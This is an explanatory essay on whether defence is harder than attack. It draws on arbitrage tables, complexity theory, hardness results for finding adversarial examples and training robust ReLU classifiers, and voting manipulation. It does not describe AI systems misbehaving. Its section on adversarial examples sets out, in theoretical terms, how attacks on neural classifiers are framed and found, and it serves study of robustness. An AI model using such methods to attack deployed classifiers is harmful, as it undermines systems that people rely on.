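# Is it harder to design an unexploitable system than to exploit one?

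## Exploits, unexploitable systems and what makes a task hard

People look for ways to turn rules to their own advantage. Taxpayers look for deductions the legislature never meant to grant, bidders look for ways to win an auction cheaply, and intruders look for mistakes in the programs that guard a network. The designers of these rules and programs want to leave no such openings. People in computer security often say that the defender's job is by nature harder than the attacker's, because a defender must stop every attack while an attacker needs only one to succeed.

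Teachers often present the claim as settled. In *Why Security is Hard*, a lecture for students at the University of Texas at Austin, Young gives it as one reason why security differs from other engineering, and course notes from Saarland University use almost the same words. *Writing Secure Code* (2002), a Microsoft Press manual, begins its discussion of "the Defender's Dilemma" with the principle that the defender must defend all points, while the attacker can choose the weakest. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists the asymmetry as one reason for expecting advanced AI models to help attackers more than defenders, though it acknowledges that some ways of building systems give strong guarantees against particular kinds of flaw.

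Others reject the claim. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, named it the "Fortification Principle" to dispute it, arguing that the advantage shifts to the defender once the attacker is inside. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the either-or view of security behind it. If a single flaw makes a system insecure, and every sizable system has flaws, then all sizable systems are equally insecure. Gaynor says security engineers instead compare what a break-in would cost the attacker with what the attacker would gain, and count themselves ahead when the cost is greater.

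Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from both sides using words like "attack", "secure" and "harder" loosely.

### Exploits and threat models

In this report, a rule-based system has stated rules that determine the response to every permitted action. Examples include statutes, board games, computer programs and trained machine-learning models. An exploit is a permitted action, or a series of them, that gives its user a result the designer meant to prevent. The designer, or defender, chooses the system and wants it to have no exploits, while the attacker looks for an exploit in the system the designer chose.

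The definition is close to what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls a hack. In *The Big Idea*, he describes a hack as something that a system permits but that its designers neither anticipated nor wanted, and he applies the word well beyond computers. The tax code, for example, has vulnerabilities, which people call loopholes, and exploits, which they call tax avoidance strategies. Schneier requires that the designers failed to foresee the hack, but a designer can foresee an exploit, as defined here, and still have no way to close it.

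An exploit in this sense uses the system's own rules. Claiming a badly drafted deduction exploits the tax code, whereas bribing the inspector goes outside it. Whether the designer should also guard against bribery depends on the threat model, which states what attackers can do, what they know and what resources they have. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) says a threat model should identify the dangers that concern the designer and explicitly put others out of scope. Its standard case assumes an attacker who can read, alter and forge nearly every message on the network but has not taken over the computers at either end. Under that model, a failure caused by the takeover of one of those computers does not count as a flaw in the protocol.

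"Unexploitable" means having no exploit within a stated set of possible actions, and the word has no definite meaning until that set is stated. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that when a defence for a machine-learning model is proposed without a threat model, critics often either cannot refute it or can refute it trivially, for instance by supposing an attacker who rewrites the model. They ask defenders to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they expect attacks to stay within those terms. If a defence promises to withstand changes to a picture up to a certain size, by a certain measure of size, an attack using another kind of change may reveal a lot about the defence but does not break it. The reviewer of *Writing Secure Code* for the IEEE makes a similar complaint, asking "What rules are those?" of the manual's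 principle that defenders must play by the rules while attackers can play dirty.

A designer also has to say what the system is for. A shop that sells nothing never suffers refund fraud, and Young quotes an old joke that the way to keep a computer secure is not to own one, switch it on or use it. Refusing every request is a complete defence and takes no effort to design. So the claim that defence is hard can only be about systems that must do some amount of useful work, and how hard it is will depend on how much. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that reviewers expect a defence to preserve the model's usefulness and speed, while attacks don't have to meet this requirement.

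### Four tasks and three measures

"Attack" and "defence" cover four tasks. Finding an exploit means producing one attack that works against a given system. Proving that no exploit exists means ruling out every attack on a given system that the threat model allows. Designing an unexploitable system is different because the designer can choose any system that does the required work and has no exploit. Repairing a system in use means changing something that people already rely on so that a known exploit stops working and, if possible, no new one appears.

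A designer can choose among many possible systems and needs to find only one good one. Comparing an attacker, who needs only one successful attack, with a defender, who must stop a long list of them, leaves out this freedom.

Much of the writing in support of the asymmetry is about proof. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called the prevention of all unauthorized use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one must show that one has anticipated every possible threat. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, sharpened the point by arguing that a failure can show a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because years without a break-in are compatible with an undiscovered flaw. A mathematical proof can show that a system is secure, but only under assumptions about what attackers can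 do. These arguments seem right, but they concern what people can know about a finished system and leave open how hard it is to build a good one. A program may have no exploit even if nobody can show it, and some designs come with a proof of their security.

Part of the gap also comes from what each side chooses to claim. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* observes that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while readers expect a defence to hold across many models, datasets and attackers. The gap would narrow if defenders promised only to stop one particular attack, or if attackers promised to break every system.

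"Harder" also needs defining, because people measure difficulty in at least three ways. One is how many steps a computer needs and how fast that number grows with the size of the system, which is the measure complexity theory uses to sort problems. Another is money or labour, which is what Gaynor has in mind. A third is whether a solution exists. The attacker's task is impossible if there is no exploit, and so is the designer's if the requirements contradict one another.

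The same system can be easy to exploit by one of these measures and hard by another. Herley mentions having used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. An exploit exists, since someone could guess the password. A computer can very quickly list all 26⁶ candidates, about 309 million, but trying them is harder if the retailer's website slows down or blocks repeated guesses, and the account may hold nothing worth the trouble. By Herley's own argument, this doesn't prove the password safe, but it fits Gaynor's view that an exploit may not be worth anyone's effort even if it exists and takes little computation to find.

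The pessimists' strongest claims are about whether an unexploitable system can exist. Young tells students that perfect security is probably impossible in any useful system, and Schneier writes that all systems are hackable because even the best rules will be incomplete or inconsistent. That would settle the question if it were true of every rule-based system, so it helps to look at a small one.

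### An exchange table

Suppose a trading post deals in three goods at fixed rates. One unit of A buys 2 of B, one unit of B buys 3 of C, and one unit of C buys 0.2 of A. The post fills every order and charges no fee. The threat model allows traders to make any series of swaps and do nothing else. The operator wants people to be able to exchange goods, but doesn't want anyone to get richer just by trading back to the good they started with.

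The table fails because a trader who starts with 10 units of A can exchange them for 20 of B, then 60 of C, then 12 of A. Each round trip multiplies the trader's holdings by 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2, so four trips more than double them. Economists call this arbitrage.

With three goods, anyone can find the profitable circle by hand. With many, it takes a program such as Sedgewick and Wayne's *Arbitrage.java*. No rate in its sample table of five currencies looks odd, but 1,000 US dollars buy 741 euros, which buy about 1,012 Canadian dollars, which buy about 1,007 US dollars. The program replaces each rate with the negative of its logarithm. This turns multiplication into addition, so a circle of rates whose product is above 1 becomes a circle of distances whose sum is below 0. For the trading post, the three distances are −0.693, −1.099 and 1.609, which add up to −0.182.

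The attacker's problem is now about shortest routes on a map where some roads have negative length. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, is unsuitable when lengths can be negative, according to course notes from the University of Toronto. The notes recommend other algorithms, including Bellman–Ford, which Sedgewick and Wayne use. Bellman–Ford gives the starting good a distance of 0, then goes through the whole list of swaps repeatedly, shortening the recorded distance to a good whenever a swap offers a shorter way there. Among *n* goods, a route that visits no good twice has at most *n* − 1 swaps. If the distances are still shrinking after *n* − 1 rounds, some route must contain a profitable circle, which the program can trace and print. If the distances have settled, no profitable circle exists. In the worst case the running time grows as the cube of the number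 of currencies, which is fast by the standards of the subject. Rounding errors aside, the same run either finds an exploit or proves that there is none, so here those two tasks take the same amount of computation.

The designer can skip the search altogether. Give the goods prices of 6, 3 and 1, and let every rate be the price of the good that the trader hands over divided by the price of the good that the trader receives. A to B is 6/3 = 2 and B to C is 3/1 = 3, as before, but C to A is now 1/6 in place of 0.2. Around any circle each price appears once above the line and once below it:

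(6/3) × (3/1) × (1/6) = 1.

Everything cancels for any prices and a circle of any length. The post still makes every swap it made before, so its safety doesn't come from refusing trades. Ellerman (1990), in *An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization*, traces the condition to the economist Augustin Cournot in 1838 and also gives the converse. When traders can reverse every swap at the reciprocal rate, a table is free of arbitrage if and only if its rates come from a single list of prices. A designer who starts from prices can therefore produce every safe table of that kind.

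Repair is slightly more awkward, because there are several ways to do it. The operator can lower the rate from C to A to 1/6, the rate from A to B to 5/3, or the rate from B to C to 2.5. Each change removes the arbitrage, but each is worse for different traders. *No‐arbitrage matrices of exchange rates* (Maldonado, Egozcue and Pawlowsky‐Glahn, 2021) offers one way to choose, which is to define a distance between a faulty table and the set of arbitrage-free ones and compute the nearest arbitrage-free table.

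Rounding can still make the table exploitable. An operator who posts rates to two decimal places will write 1/6 as 0.17, and the rates around the circle then multiply to 1.02. One might call such a table nearly unexploitable, meaning that the best exploit gains less than a stated amount. That amount should limit the total gain rather than the gain per round trip, since about 35 round trips at 2 per cent double a trader's stock. Rounding every rate down avoids the problem but gives traders slightly worse terms.

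Changing the threat model does more damage. If a market in the next town pays 8 units of C for one of A, a trader can buy A at the post for 6, sell it in the town for 8, and come back to do it again. No fixed list of prices can prevent this, because the outside price can change. Schneier's remark that all systems are hackable may be true of real trading posts, which usually have other markets nearby, but it is false of the price table under its original threat model.

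Under that threat model, the trading post fits the opening claim exactly, since the attacker needs only one profitable circle and the defender must close them all. Ten goods allow 1,112,073 different round trips that visit no good twice, but the designer can make all of them unprofitable by giving each good a price and setting every rate to the ratio of two prices. This takes one division per rate, at most *n*² for *n* goods, while the attacker's search may need on the order of *n*³ steps. Design here is therefore at least as easy as attack in both computation and labour, and an unexploitable table exists for any number of goods. The number of possible attacks doesn't make design harder, because one condition on the rates rules them all out. Someone who thinks defence is harder in general has to argue that most systems worth building have no such condition, or that finding it takes more work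 than finding an exploit.

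## Finding one attack compared with ruling out every attack

The trading post was easy to make safe because one condition on its rates covered every round trip. A more general argument for pessimism rests on the logical form of the attacker's and the designer's questions, and would apply to almost any system. It uses a few terms from complexity theory.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking whether there is a profitable circle among *n* goods is in P, since Bellman–Ford takes on the order of *n*³ steps.

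NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers anyone can check quickly given a solution. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

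The class coNP is the reverse, in which "no" answers are quick to check. "Is Facebook free of such groups?" is a coNP question. One group of 300 friends proves the answer is no, but if the answer is yes, there may be no short proof.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ) contains questions of the form "is there a choice *x* such that every *y* passes a quick test?" The Dagstuhl seminar *Optimization at the Second Level* (2022) gives the example of whether there is a way to set taxes that brings in a reasonable revenue for every possible behaviour of the citizens. Someone who is shown a tax schedule that works still can't check it quickly, because the citizens can behave in so many ways. NP is the first level of the hierarchy, and each higher level adds one more alternation of "is there" and "for every".

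Now let *s* stand for a system and *a* for an attack, and suppose that it is quick to check whether *a* beats *s*.

- The attacker asks whether there is an *a* that beats *s*. This question is in NP.
- The verifier, who wants to prove a finished system safe, asks whether every *a* fails against *s*. This is in coNP.
- The designer asks whether there is an *s* that every *a* fails against. This is in Σ₂ᵖ.

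We can picture a grid with a row for every possible system, a column for every possible attack, and a cross wherever the attack succeeds. The attacker searches one row for a cross. The verifier checks every cell in that row to make sure there are none, and the designer searches the grid for a row with no crosses.

### Counting the cases

If 20 yes-or-no choices determine the system and another 20 determine the attack, the grid has 2²⁰ rows and 2²⁰ columns, or about a million of each. An attacker facing a fixed system tries at most about a million attacks. A designer who searches the whole grid makes up to 2⁴⁰ trials, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million trials a second, the attacker needs at most about one second and the designer nearly 13 days. Each added design choice doubles the designer's maximum number of trials and leaves the attacker's unchanged.

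A trillion trials is the upper limit, and a designer can finish with far fewer by dropping each system after one attack beats it and stopping the search after finding a safe one. Suppose that one system in a hundred is safe and that one attack in a thousand works against each unsafe system. A designer who picks systems at random will test about 99 unsafe ones before reaching a safe one, at roughly a thousand trials each, or about 99,000 in total. Confirming that the safe system is safe takes another million trials, so the search adds only about a tenth to the work of verification. The total approaches a trillion only if safe systems are extremely rare or absent and the unsafe ones have very few exploits.

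The attacker's and verifier's tasks are also more alike than their two classes suggest. An attacker who tries every attack on a safe system runs the same million trials as the verifier and finds nothing. Any program that always answers the attacker's question correctly also answers the verifier's once "yes" and "no" are swapped, as Bellman–Ford did for the trading post. The tasks differ in the evidence they produce, since one working attack is enough to show that a system is exploitable, while a safe system may have no proof of its safety much shorter than the list of failed attacks.

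### Membership in a class and hardness

In *Why Cyberattacks Are Easier Than Cyberdefense*, Ramos and Kreinovich use these forms to explain the difference in difficulty. They write S(*a*, *s*) for "attack *a* succeeds against system *s*" and assume that this is quick to check, since one can launch the attack and see. Finding an attack means answering ∃*a* S(*a*, *s*), where ∃ stands for "there is". Finding a defence means answering ∃*s* ∀*a* ¬S(*a*, *s*), where ∀ stands for "for every" and ¬ for "not". The attacker's question is on the first level of the hierarchy and the designer's is on the second. Ramos and Kreinovich acknowledge that nobody knows whether second-level problems are harder in general, but most computer scientists believe they are. They conclude that this is why cyberattacks are easier than cyberdefence.

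Their own comparison with war is a problem for the argument that defence is harder because one design must withstand every attack. They start from the view that defence is generally easier than attack in military conflicts, and attribute this to brute force, which matters less in computing than ingenuity. But a general planning a fortress also wants one plan that withstands every assault. If defence is still easier in war, that requirement can't be what makes defence hard.

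The argument is incomplete because belonging to a class doesn't make a problem hard. Σ₂ᵖ contains all of P, so it includes many easy problems. For example, "Is there an exchange table on which no round trip makes a profit?" has exactly the designer's form, but it is easy to answer because setting the exchange rates from a single list of prices produces such a table. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it quickly. A problem that is both in the class and hard for it is complete for the class, and complete problems are the hardest in the class.

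Completeness depends on details that the quantifiers leave out. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (Poss, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) covers planning problems in which a designer picks a plan and an adversary picks the circumstances. The adversary usually represents uncertainty about prices or demand. Linear inequalities describe what each may choose, and the plan has to meet its constraints in every circumstance. In all the problems in the table below, the task is to decide whether there is a plan that works against every choice of the adversary, and the adversary's options don't depend on the plan.

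| | Designer chooses from a continuous range | Designer chooses whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary chooses from a continuous range | in P | NP-complete |
| Adversary chooses whole numbers | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

When both sides have continuous choices, the design problem is easy, even though the plan must withstand every choice of the adversary. A theorem called linear programming duality guarantees that if no choice of the adversary can do damage, a short list of numbers proves it. The designer can therefore search for the plan and the list together instead of checking every choice. At the trading post, the list is a set of prices. Whenever a table has no profitable circle, there are prices such that no rate exceeds the ratio of the two prices involved, and anyone can check them quickly.

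When only the adversary is restricted to whole numbers, choosing a good plan is coNP-complete, which puts it in the same class as verifying a finished plan. By this measure, the freedom to choose does not make the designer's problem harder. But if the plan consists of whole numbers of unlimited size and also affects what the adversary can do, Poss and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can solve it correctly in every case.

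However, high complexity is common when both sides make discrete choices. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) takes 26 classical NP-complete problems and proves that several natural two-player versions of them are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In one, a saboteur removes a limited number of people from a network so that an opponent can't find a group of a given size who are all mutual friends. The saboteur must find one choice that defeats every reply, while the opponent only has to find one surviving group. The second quantifier therefore applies to whichever side must commit to a choice that withstands every reply, and that side can be the attacker.

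If the opponent may protect some people before the sabotage starts, the question becomes whether they can choose whom to protect so that, whatever the saboteur removes, some group survives. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the polynomial hierarchy* (2024) proves that several games of protection and sabotage are complete for the second or third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

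These results have practical consequences. In *Linear Objective Problems*, Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026) consider a planner who knows only a range for each cost and wants to limit regret, the extra cost of the chosen plan compared with the best one. They prove that finding the plan with the smallest worst-case regret is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for a large family of problems, including packing a knapsack and planning a salesman's tour. Unless levels of the hierarchy turn out to be equal, these problems therefore can't be quickly translated into integer programs of reasonable size, the usual tool for hard planning problems.

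### Attacking and training a neural network

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) give the hardness proof that Ramos and Kreinovich lack, for the widely used ReLU classifiers. A ReLU classifier is a neural network built from additions, multiplications by constants and the function ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0). It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, and returns a label. The attacker starts from a given input and may change each number by at most ε. An attack succeeds if the changed input, known as an adversarial example, gets a different label.

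Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete (Theorem 3.1). The problem is in NP because anyone can run the network on a proposed input and compare the labels. To show that it is hard, they translate 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into it. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables makes a formula true, where the formula consists of three-term clauses joined by "and".

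The translation works because ReLU networks can compute logical operations. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − *x* represents "not *x*", and ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) represents "*x* and *y*" because it equals 1 only when both are 1. Given a formula, Marro and Lombardi build a network with one input number per variable. Every number in the starting input is ½, and ε is also ½, so the attacker can change each number to anything between 0 and 1. A number above ½ counts as "true" and any other as "false". The network labels the starting input 0, and it labels any other input 1 if the formula is true for those values and 0 if it isn't.

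For example, a classifier could encode the formula "(*p* or *q*) and (not *p* or not *q*)", which uses two-term clauses to keep it short. Changing the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.2) makes *p* true and *q* false, so the formula becomes true and the label changes. For any formula encoded this way, an adversarial example exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A quick method that found an attack on any ReLU classifier whenever one existed would therefore solve 3SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

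Theorem 3.7 concerns the person who trains the network by choosing its parameters. Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some valid setting of the parameters makes the network robust on one given input, so that no permitted change to that input alters the label. They start from the problem of deciding whether a formula with two groups of variables has a setting of the first group that makes it false for every setting of the second. The first group becomes the network's parameters and the second its input. As before, the label changes when the formula is true, so a setting of the parameters is robust if the attacker cannot make the formula true.

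With one parameter *t* and one input *y*, the formula might be "(*t* or *y*) and (*t* or not *y*)". If the trainer sets *t* to true, the formula is true whatever *y* is, and any change to the input alters the label. If the trainer sets *t* to false, the attacker would need *y* to be both true and false, so the network is robust. The right choice is easy to see in a formula this short, but in long formulas the two groups of variables can interact in complicated ways, and nobody knows a quick method that works for every formula.

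The printed statement of Theorem 3.7 has a logical slip that would make the problem trivial. As printed, the problem is to find a parameter setting such that, *if* the setting is valid, the network is robust. An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so any invalid setting would do. In the translation, valid settings contain only 0s and 1s, so a trainer could always satisfy the printed formula by entering a 2. The main proof in the appendix uses "and" instead of "if", so the setting must be valid and the network must be robust. With this correction, the theorem holds. The appendix has the reverse slip in its proof that the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, where it requires every candidate input to lie within ε of the original and keep its label. It should require only that inputs within ε keep their label, which is also easy to fix.

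The validity condition also matters because a trainer who could set every weight in a network to zero would get the same label for every input, which is perfectly robust but useless. Marro and Lombardi don't require the network to be accurate. They rule out this solution by fixing most of the network and restricting the remaining parameters to 0 or 1. The designer in their proof only chooses values for variables in a given formula, and so has much less freedom than someone designing a system from scratch.

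### From the theorems to real designers

Both theorems concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose networks that encode formulas without asking how likely such networks are in practice, and they accept that guaranteeing robustness may sometimes take only reasonable effort. They still expect the gap to matter, because two-quantifier formulas are much harder for existing software than ordinary satisfiability problems and because researchers keep breaking new defences. The second reason is weaker evidence, since other attacker advantages that Marro and Lombardi list, such as being able to study the finished model, would produce the same pattern.

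The attacker's problem is also hard in the worst case, since it is NP-complete, but Marro and Lombardi's experiments suggest that it often isn't hard in practice. They ran seven quick attack methods, none guaranteed to find the best attack, on small networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and compared the results with those of an exact solver. Where the solver found the closest adversarial example that exists, the closest one from the quick methods was on average only about 4 per cent further from the original image for digits, and about 2 per cent further for photographs.

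Some theoretical results also favor attackers. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, considered inputs whose *n* components vary independently and classifiers that already get some constant share of them wrong. They proved that there is a fast attack on such classifiers that changes only on the order of √*n* components, which is a hundred out of ten thousand, give or take a constant factor. A designer who relies on attacks being hard to compute needs them to be hard on typical inputs. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, show that this approach can work for at least one learning task, but that it always requires some problems in NP to be hard on average, which is a stronger assumption than worst-case hardness.

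The claim that design is strictly harder than attack also depends on the unproved conjecture that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, meaning that its levels are different. If P and NP were the same class, a computer could quickly check whether every attack on a given system fails. Whether any system passes that check would then be an NP question, so a computer could answer it quickly too. A proof that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* listed P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026, a week after OpenAI and Anthropic announced proofs of a simpler algebraic variant.

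Most researchers expect P and NP to differ, so it is reasonable to assume they do. But even with a proof, we would know little about how hard a particular attack or design is. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that P could differ from NP while existing software still solves the problems people care about well, and that P could equal NP through a method too slow to use.

NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal if and only if NP equals coNP, which would mean that every true statement of the form "all attacks on this system fail" has a short proof that anyone can check quickly. If NP and Σ₂ᵖ differ, as conjectured, then for any method of proof, some safe systems have no such proof.

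A designer can avoid those systems by asking whether there is a system with a short proof that every attack on it fails. A checker only has to verify the proof, not work through every attack, so this question is in NP, like the attacker's. It may still be hard to answer, and a designer who insists on a short proof will pass over safe systems that lack one. For the trading post, this rules out no safe tables, since every safe table comes with a list of prices. People who design ciphers and critical software often choose a system because its safety is easy to prove. Marro and Lombardi describe another way around their own theorem, a defence that tests each input as it arrives and is harder to fool than to run.

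Theorem 3.7 applies to a designer who must find a safe setting for any given network, or show that none exists. Few designers have to do this, since most can change the network, the formula or the rules until they have a system they know how to prove safe. This works only if such a system can also do what they need.

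## Voting rules and auctions

A theorem about voting rules addresses whether a safe system can do what people need. An election should reflect what the voters want, but the rule has only their ballots to work from, and voters can fill these in however they like. A voter manipulates an election when they misstate their preferences on the ballot and get a result they prefer to the one an honest ballot would have produced. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain this way, whatever the others do. Such a rule is unexploitable under a threat model in which a single voter may cast any valid ballot but do nothing else.

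The Borda count is not strategy-proof. With four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to the next, then 1 and 0, and the candidate with the most points wins. Suppose Ruth prefers A, then B, C and D, while Sam and Tom both prefer B, then A, C and D. If all three vote honestly, B beats A by 8 points to 7. But if Ruth votes A, C, D, B, then A wins by 7 to 6, even though two of the three voters like B best.

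| Ballots | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote honestly | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Ruth puts B last | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ruth puts B last, Sam and Tom put A last | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

In the last row, Sam and Tom retaliate by voting B, C, D, A. C now ties for first place, although all three voters prefer both A and B to C. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives other reasons for designers to care about manipulation: well-informed voters gain influence that other voters lose, people waste effort on tactics, and the ballots no longer show how popular each candidate is.

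### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Other voting rules have the same problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved that voters can sometimes manipulate any rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule names exactly one winner for every possible set of ballots, and chance plays no part.
- Voters may have any ranking of the alternatives as their true preference.
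- At least three alternatives can win, each for some set of ballots.
- The rule is not a dictatorship, meaning that the result depends on more than one voter's ballot.

For any such rule, there is some combination of preferences in which at least one voter gains by misreporting.

The full proof is long, but one special case takes only a few lines. There are three voters and three alternatives, and the rule elects any alternative that two of the voters put first. Ruth prefers A, then B, then C. Sam prefers B, then C, then A, and Tom prefers C, then A, then B. Each alternative has one first place, so the designer is free to pick any winner, but whichever one the designer picks, one voter can get a result he or she prefers by lying. If the rule elects A, Sam gets his worst result, and he can make C win by putting it first. If it elects B, Tom can make A win by putting it first, and if it elects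 C, Ruth can make B win by putting it first.

Very few rules escape the theorem. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, give the complete list of strategy-proof rules for voters with unrestricted preferences. Some of these rules elect one particular voter's favourite from a fixed list. The others, such as majority voting between two candidates, have only two possible winners, and moving the winner up a ballot never makes it lose. Changing the form of the ballot doesn't help either, because Gibbard proved more generally that only trivial games guarantee every player, whatever their preferences, a strategy that is best no matter what the others do.

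Using chance helps a little. Conitzer and Walsh report Gibbard's 1977 theorem that every strategy-proof rule involving chance is a lottery over very simple rules, in each of which either at most one voter's ballot matters or at most two alternatives can win. One such lottery draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn. But a candidate who is the first choice of 5 per cent of voters and detested by everyone else has a one in twenty chance of winning.

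For elections that meet the four conditions, the designer's task is therefore impossible, however much computing power or ingenuity is available.

### Making manipulation hard to compute

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't establish how difficult manipulation is. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to rank 20 candidates, and a voter might have to search through them for one that works. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) suggested using this difficulty as a defence, by choosing a rule that makes it easy to find the winner but hard to find a manipulation. They assumed that the manipulator knows every other ballot, so that the defence would depend only on computational difficulty.

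They began by showing that many common rules have no such protection. The manipulator can put the favoured candidate first and then fill the ballot from the top down, giving each place to any candidate who can take it without stopping the favourite from winning. Ruth can find her false ballot this way. Putting A first brings A to 7 points. B has 6 from the other two ballots, so second place would take B to 8 and third place would produce a tie. She gives those places to C and D and puts B last. With 20 candidates, this method needs at most about 400 checks. It works whenever the rule gives each candidate a score that is easy to compute, depends only on whom the manipulator ranks below that candidate, and never falls when that group grows. The Borda count and plurality voting are among the rules that meet these conditions.

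The method fails for second-order Copeland, a voting rule that resembles the tie-breaking rules of some chess federations. The rule compares every pair of candidates by majority vote and scores each candidate by wins minus losses. If candidates tie, it elects the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving one candidate up the ballot can help everyone who has beaten that candidate, including the favourite's rivals, so the manipulator can't fill the ballot one place at a time.

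Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a successful manipulation exists under this rule is NP-complete. Like Marro and Lombardi, they encoded logical formulas, in this case as elections. Each variable *p* has two candidates, "*p*" and "not *p*". The manipulator's vote breaks the tie between them, and the loser counts as true. Each three-term clause has a rival candidate who has beaten the candidates for its three terms. This rival catches up with the favourite only if all three win their remaining contests. The favourite therefore wins outright exactly when every clause contains at least one loser, which makes the formula true.

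The single transferable vote (STV) is much more widely used. To fill one seat, it eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, transfers those ballots to their next choices, and repeats until someone has a majority. Ireland elects its president this way. As Conitzer and Walsh recount, Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that STV is also NP-hard to manipulate, even for a single voter who knows all the other ballots.

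These results only apply when the number of candidates can grow without limit. With five candidates there are just 120 rankings, and a voter can try them all. The results also describe the worst case, and typical elections may be much easier to manipulate. In *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, Walsh (2009) tested this on millions of simulated STV elections with up to 128 candidates. Some used random ballots and others used real votes, such as ten teams of scientists' rankings of 32 possible trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. In every election, a program either found a way for one voter to make a chosen candidate win or proved that there was none, usually in seconds and never in more than a few minutes. In the worst case, the method on which Walsh based the program could need up to 62 per cent more work for each extra candidate, or more than 10²⁶ steps for 128 candidates. On random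 ballots, the work grew by about 0.8 per cent per candidate.

Walsh left open whether groups of voters would find STV harder to manipulate. Under the Borda count, planning a manipulation is easy for one voter but NP-hard for two who coordinate. But Conitzer and Walsh describe a simple method that never needs more than one manipulator above the minimum, so a group can avoid the hard problem by recruiting one more person.

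### How often manipulation works

Several theorems limit the prospects of finding another rule that is hard to manipulate in nearly every election. They assume that voters choose their rankings at random, with every ranking equally likely. In these theorems, ε is a rule's distance from the few rules that escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, measured as the share of all possible sets of ballots for which the winner would have to change to turn the rule into one of those few.

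In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) proved that if one of *n* voters, chosen at random, replaces an honest ballot with a random one, that voter benefits with probability at least Cε⁶/*n*, where C is a very small constant. For neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/*n*, with a more reasonable constant C′. However, three alternatives allow only six rankings, so manipulation is easy to compute regardless of this result.

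In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) proved that under neutral rules for *k* ≥ 4 alternatives, some voter can gain by misreporting in at least a share ε²/(10⁴*n*³*k*³⁰) of all possible sets of ballots. Mossel and Rácz then proved a result that doesn't require neutrality, but with a much smaller bound, ε¹⁵/(10³⁹*n*⁶⁷*k*¹⁶⁶). In both cases, a bound of the same general form holds even if voters use only a crude lie, reordering four adjacent names on the ballot.

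These bounds shrink only as fixed powers of *n* and *k*, so no acceptable rule can make successful manipulation exponentially rare on random ballots. But they are almost useless for judging a particular election. For 100 voters, five alternatives and ε = 0.1, Isaksson and colleagues guarantee that about one set of ballots in 10³³ is open to manipulation, and Mossel and Rácz guarantee about one in 10³⁰⁴. The true shares may be far larger, since Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight. Friedgut and colleagues add that real votes are not uniformly random, and that perhaps only a few voters can find a manipulation efficiently. Walsh's experiments are therefore better evidence that computation is a weak barrier in practice.

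A large electorate gives more protection. Under plurality voting with *n* voters, according to Friedgut and colleagues, the share of cases in which a given voter can manipulate the result is at most on the order of 1/√*n*. Conitzer and Walsh describe a similar threshold for groups. For a large class of rules, and under some assumptions about how people vote, groups much smaller than √*n* can almost never change the result, while much larger ones almost always can. For a million voters, √*n* is a thousand.

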